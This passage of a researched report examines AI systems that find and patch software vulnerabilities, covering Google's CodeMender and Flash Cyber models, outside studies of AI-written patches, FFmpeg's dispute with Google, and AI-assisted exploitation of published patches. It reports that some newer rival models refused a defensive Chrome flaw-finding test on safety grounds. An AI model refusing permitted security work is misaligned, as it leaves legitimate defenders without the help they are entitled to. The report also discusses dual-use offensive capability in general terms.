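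In June, *How Google Cloud Security uses AI internally* (Betz and Shah, 2026) described Google Cloud's system, which also finds and fixes flaws. Betz and Shah say that fewer than 7% of the flaws simpler AI scanners report are real. Google Cloud's scanner, Mantis, summarises each file, then each directory, then the whole project, so that its agents can understand the structure without reading everything. This cuts the text the models process by more than 85%. A strategist agent uses the summaries to choose risky areas, and research agents read the source code there. Other agents remove duplicates and doubtful findings, and a sandbox runs proof-of-concept exploits for the rest. A separate set of agents writes fuzz targets.

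Google Cloud's discovery tools automatically send their findings to a patching pipeline. One agent reproduces the crash, a second traces the steps that led to it, a third writes a patch, and a fourth recompiles the code and runs the tests. Only patches that pass go to a human reviewer. Betz and Shah describe this pipeline for Google but mention neither Big Sleep nor CodeMender, and they don't report how many flaws it has fixed.

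Google has released the core of Mantis as open source. InfoQ's *Google Mantis* describes more than 15 tools, including one that reproduces crashes and one that writes patches. Google recommends cheap models for sorting findings and stronger ones for these two harder jobs. It also warns users not to filter out low-risk findings too eagerly, since some may be real.

Google's Mandiant subsidiary has another system for finding flaws. *Google Cloud unveils AI harness that finds flaws fast* (Tarre, 2026) reported in August that Mandiant had used the system for ten months in code reviews and in investigations after thefts of source code, with human experts checking the results. Some of these systems may share components, but Google has not explained how they are related.

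### Who can use the tools

Google sells CodeMender through its cloud platform, either separately or as part of a package called AI Threat Defense. *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (deSouza, 2026) announced the launch on 27 May 2026. The package combines CodeMender and Gemini with Mandiant's advice and the products of Wiz, Google's cloud security business. Wiz maps which of a customer's systems are open to the internet and which can reach sensitive data, so a flaw in an exposed payment service can take priority over the same flaw in an internal tool. Lighter models scan broadly and continuously, while the expensive ones focus on the systems most at risk.

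A Wiz agent passes this information to CodeMender and directs it to write and test patches. In July, the option for Wiz to start CodeMender's scans was still "coming soon". The package also records which model wrote each patch and when, which should help if a patch later proves faulty. DeSouza says the goal is to cut repair times from weeks to minutes but gives no results from customers.

Google does not sell its specialised Flash Cyber models to everyone, and one of its own examples shows why. Popa and Flynn report that Google's researchers used 3.5 Flash Cyber for two hours and found flaws in public interfaces that could let an attacker run code remotely, as well as a memory-safety flaw in a sensitive service. The model then wrote a completely reliable exploit that got past two standard defences.

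The Fairwind Program, which Flynn launched on 2 September 2026, gives selected organisations CodeMender with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google prioritises governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and large technology platforms. Google announced more than 650 partners, but Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* refers only to "a set of" partners with access to the cyber models, so the number using them may be smaller. Google runs background checks on applicants. Only a partner's internal security teams may use the models, and the partner must log all use and may not share or resell access. Partners may simulate attacks or analyse malware, but only for defence or academic research.

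Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender with publicly available models. Volunteer maintainers are not among the programme's priority groups and are more likely to encounter CodeMender through patches from OSS-Fuzz.

Google has since given Fairwind partners early access to its general-purpose models too. Zorz reported on 1 October that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get a version of Gemini 4 Argon without the guardrails meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Wiz used Argon to find a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, but Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had patched the flaw. Argon opened to everyone on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026).

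Its successor, Carbon, followed on 28 October. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing*, reported that a small group of defenders would get it first and other Fairwind partners gradually after them. It became generally available on 10 November (paddo, 2026, *Two Hours of Carbon*), so even the first group had only a 13-day head start. Flynn had argued that early access gives defenders time to harden their systems before attackers can exploit the same capabilities. Thirteen days is not long for that, given that OpenSSL took 30 days to publish the fix for a single low-severity flaw. But the public versions of both models have safeguards against misuse, so defenders with unrestricted access may keep some advantage while those safeguards hold.

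## Controlled tests and maintainers' experience of AI reports and fixes

Google has published several tests of the Flash Cyber models that CodeMender uses, but most measure how well the models find flaws. Outside researchers have examined repair more closely, though with other companies' models. None of these tests covers the work of the maintainers who receive the reports and patches, which the developers of FFmpeg, the open-source media library, have described publicly.

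### Google's tests of the Flash Cyber models

Popa and Flynn compared Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber with other models in four tests when they introduced it in July 2026. One test used *CyberGym*, a public benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, in which an agent writes proof-of-concept inputs that trigger the flaws. The benchmark does not test patching, which its developers list as a possible extension. Google let CodeMender call the model up to five times before submitting one report, and described the result as competitive with much larger models.

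That comparison is loose because Google took its rivals' scores from the companies that make the models, and those companies may have used different harnesses or fewer attempts. Such differences changed scores greatly in the Naptime tests. Five calls to a small model may still be cheaper than one call to a large one, which is Google's main argument for using small models, but Popa and Flynn did not give the cost of a report.

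The Big Sleep team built an evaluation of critical, hard-to-find flaws in complex software such as Chrome and Safari. It is separate from CyberGym, which some press reports wrongly credit to the team. Google scored it by pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt, so repeated calls could not raise the score. Flash Cyber clearly beat Google's ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash models.

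Google also used pass@1 for a test on Chrome's commit-scanning pipeline, which checks new changes to the browser's code. The flaws were not public, so the models could not have learned the answers from published reports. Flash Cyber again did much better than 3.5 Flash. The newest rival model in the comparison was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because later versions of rival models refused the task on safety grounds. Those refusals matter to a security team choosing a tool, but they don't show how many flaws the newer models could have found.

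In the last test, each model had the same number of runs on Chrome's V8 engine. Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues, including ten that neither of the others found, compared with 47 for 3.5 Flash and 36 for Opus 4.6. The specialised training therefore raised the total by about a sixth over the ordinary Flash model, a useful but fairly modest gain.

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026) reports that the next version scored 47.2% at pass@1 on CWE-Bench, a patching benchmark run by the company Collinear, while a leading rival scored 47.8% at a much higher cost. Both models failed on more than half of the tasks at the first attempt. On finding flaws, the new model scored 86.2% on CyberGym, according to Plumb's *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (2026), and more than 70% on an internal Google test covering 20 programming languages. These benchmarks contain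 different tasks, so the gap between the scores is only a rough measure, but it suggests that the model is much better at finding flaws than at fixing them.

Google also says that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as the best commercial models. It doesn't say how many patches each model attempted, who judged them correct, or whether a refusal counted as a failure. If the other models refused many of these tasks, as they did in July, their guardrails could explain as much of the difference as the ability of Google's model.

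### 1Password's study of AI-written patches

The largest outside test of AI vulnerability repair in 2026 came from the password-manager company 1Password. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Two were in Google products, Chrome and Gemini CLI, but the test did not include CodeMender. All six vulnerabilities became public between March and May 2026, too late for the models to have learned the fixes in training, and each official fix changed several files, functions or code paths.

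Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability. Depending on the attempt, the model had to patch in one go, could use a validator to check and improve its patch, or could explore freely. The researchers also varied the prompts, some of which gave wrong information about the cause or the right fix, as a mistaken developer might. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked for the official patch.

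1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of LLM-written patches succeeded, meaning that they closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. Another 20.1% removed the vulnerability but damaged something else, for example by rejecting valid input along with the malicious kind. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both. Success rose to 31% when the models had only correct guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. CodeMender has to work out the root cause for itself, so a mistake at that stage could lead to a faulty patch.

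Even the patches that worked were often fragile. In Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and so runs code. A proper fix replaces that component with a restricted version. Both models often kept the original component and tried to neutralise dangerous characters in the input, which stops the known attack but may not stop one written differently. More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability had this kind of weakness.

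The figures are uncertain because the two models under test graded all the patches, and the researchers averaged their grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) makes several good points about the method, though the evidence doesn't establish its accusation that the company was deliberately deceptive. The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the official fix as correct, although the Linux maintainers' fix contained an error that they corrected soon afterwards. By flyingpenguin's count from the paper, 248 of the 783 Linux patches repeated this error and the graders detected it in only 24, so in that case the grading made the models look better than they were.

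Other choices probably made the models look worse. 1Password acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have held them back, and some of the prompts were deliberately misleading. The test had no human baseline, and the Linux example shows that experts make mistakes on such fixes too. Both models have since been superseded. It would be wrong to assume that CodeMender also fails three times out of four, especially on simpler crashes that come with a test input. But the result shows that little can be concluded from an agent having produced a patch.

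A smaller test, *cve bench*, supports the same conclusion. It gave five models, including GPT-5.5, 20 real vulnerabilities to fix, and the best model solved half.

### How a patch can pass its tests and leave the flaw

*PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch "plausible" if the program compiles, the original attack no longer works and the existing tests pass. A plausible patch can still be wrong. For example, deleting an important function may stop a crash, and the tests will still pass if none of them uses that function.

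*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomplete fix that people wrote for plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file whose name began with "../", which made the library write the file outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the file's full path began with the folder's path. This blocked the reported attack, but the check compared characters, not folders. If the chosen folder was named "target", a file could still be written to a neighbouring folder named "target_EVIL", because that path begins with the same characters. The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later by adding to the check the separator that marks the end of a folder's name.

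Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system to catch such mistakes. One agent writes an exploit and another writes a patch that stops it. The first agent then attacks the patched program, and every new exploit that works becomes a further test for the patch. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, the first agent found another working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one.

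The researchers judged the final patches with exploits that neither agent had seen. A single attempt by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix also blocks, and the adversarial system's extra testing raised this to 84.7%. On attacks that get past the official fix, the rate rose from 42.1% to 62.5%, which still left more than a third unblocked.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents and found that checking a patch only against the original exploit inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. At that rate, an agent that appeared to fix 55% of flaws would have fixed about 30%. About one in four of the fixes was a developer's patch that the model had memorised, which would not help with a new vulnerability. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reached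 a similar conclusion about basic tests, using 209 cases from 20 projects.

These results are directly relevant to CodeMender, which also tests its patches by rerunning the original crashing input. Its other checks should catch some bad patches that this test misses, but Google hasn't published figures on how many. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the current backlog of vulnerabilities. In open-source projects, the maintainers have to do that review.

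### FFmpeg's dispute with Google

FFmpeg processes video in Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and many other products, and volunteers do almost all the work on it. On 8 August 2025, FFmpeg developer Niedermayer (2025) told the project's mailing list in *fuzzer and security issues* that OSS-Fuzz had 57 open issues, including 17 security vulnerabilities. Several of these vulnerabilities already had fixes, and one was in an outside library. He wrote that the rate seemed to be rising and that "fully AI" generated reports from Big Sleep were now arriving as well. The constant stream of security issues was one reason for the delay to FFmpeg 8.0.

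His message was more a request for help than an attack on Google, and his figures were for OSS-Fuzz. Big Sleep added to an existing backlog.

The public argument came that autumn, over a Big Sleep report on FFmpeg's decoder for LucasArts Smush, a 1990s video format. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the flaw affected the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game Rebel Assault II. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* describes it as a medium-impact bug, which the developers patched quickly. They still objected to getting the report without a fix, and Slashdot summarised their demand in the headline *FFmpeg To Google: Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs*.

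Google's disclosure policy made the disagreement worse. Since July 2025, Project Zero has publicly announced that it reported a flaw within a week of telling the affected project. It publishes the full details after 90 days, whether or not a patch exists. Google introduced the early notice so that companies using the affected software would know to expect a fix. Ninety days is a normal deadline for a large software company, but a volunteer may feel that Google has assigned them work and set a due date.

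There is also a good case for disclosure. In the Hacker News discussion *FFmpeg dealing with a security researcher*, one commenter pointed out that the age of the game doesn't matter if FFmpeg includes the decoder by default. An attacker can send a malicious file in the old format to any application that accepts all video files. If the flaw were kept secret, an attacker could still find it, but users couldn't protect themselves, for instance by switching off the decoder. A deadline also gives developers a reason not to leave a serious flaw open indefinitely. So Google was right to report the flaw, which I think is a separate question from who should pay for the repair.

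The patches that OSS-Fuzz has sent with its reports since July 2026 address part of the complaint. Memory-safety flaws like those in Niedermayer's backlog would now probably arrive with a proposed fix, if FFmpeg's rules allow AI-written code. The Smush report would not have included one, because it came from Big Sleep. FFmpeg's developers patched that flaw quickly, so writing the fix was not their main difficulty. The number of reports was a larger problem, and patches as unreliable as those in 1Password's study could take developers longer to check than to write themselves. The patches also don't provide the funding that FFmpeg asked for.

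### More discoveries, and faster attacks on known flaws

Google's own developers have since had a similar experience. Doug Turner, Chrome's engineering director, said in a video quoted by Plumb that vulnerability reports to its research programme had shot up "simply overnight" because of generative AI.

Overall, monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026). AI is probably an important cause, but nobody knows how important. CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, notes that a handful of vendors account for many of the new entries.

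Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431. But the number of exploited flaws is growing, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to eleven. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports 22 zero-days in August alone, so the zero-day trend could be changing.

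Google's analysts think most of the growth came from n-days, flaws that are already public and usually have a patch. An attacker can compare the code before and after a patch to find the flaw, then work out how to exploit computers that haven't installed the patch. This used to take scarce expertise. In a test, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model 18 recent Firefox security patches, and the model produced working exploits for eight of them without help.

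In September, Google's analysts described such use by attackers as a possibility, and by November they had found a case, reported in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that an attacker's AI system compared web applications before and after each patch and used the results to attack, with no person involved. This is the first such case Google has reported, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

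Publishing a patch can increase the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it. In 2024, OpenSSL reasonably left its low-severity fix until the next regular release, but the same delay would be much riskier today for a serious flaw. CodeMender can help produce a patch sooner, but users such as hospitals still have to install it, and an incomplete patch could direct attackers to the part of the flaw that remains.

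### Where the tests and the field evidence meet

The tests and developers' experience largely agree that the main bottleneck is checking, because models now find flaws and write patches faster than people can review them. Anthropic has come to the same view through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. In a May 2026 update quoted by 1Password, it said progress was now "limited by how quickly we can verify, disclose, and patch".

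The controlled tests and maintainers' experience are harder to reconcile on the quality of AI-written patches. Most of the patches in 1Password's study failed, yet open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's by October 2025. Selection may explain most of the difference, because 1Password counted every attempt, while the 72 had already passed Google's review and so reflect the work of expert reviewers as well as CodeMender. CodeMender may also be better than the agents 1Password tested, or the flaws it fixed may have been easier to repair. And acceptance doesn't prove that a patch fully fixes a flaw, as the 2016 plexus-utils fix shows.

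The evidence also conflicts on how much AI-found flaws matter. FFmpeg's developers saw a report about a 1995 game as a waste of their time. But Google Threat Intelligence Group found that half of the flaws it identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's analysts attribute the difference largely to researchers often pointing their agents at critical systems. An agent working through a large media library like FFmpeg will also report flaws in its obscure parts.

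Attackers don't necessarily exploit severe flaws, though. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported the security firm VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used about one in a hundred of the vulnerabilities found by AI. That low rate partly supports FFmpeg's complaint about priorities, but the exceptions can be urgent. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so by the end of the week.
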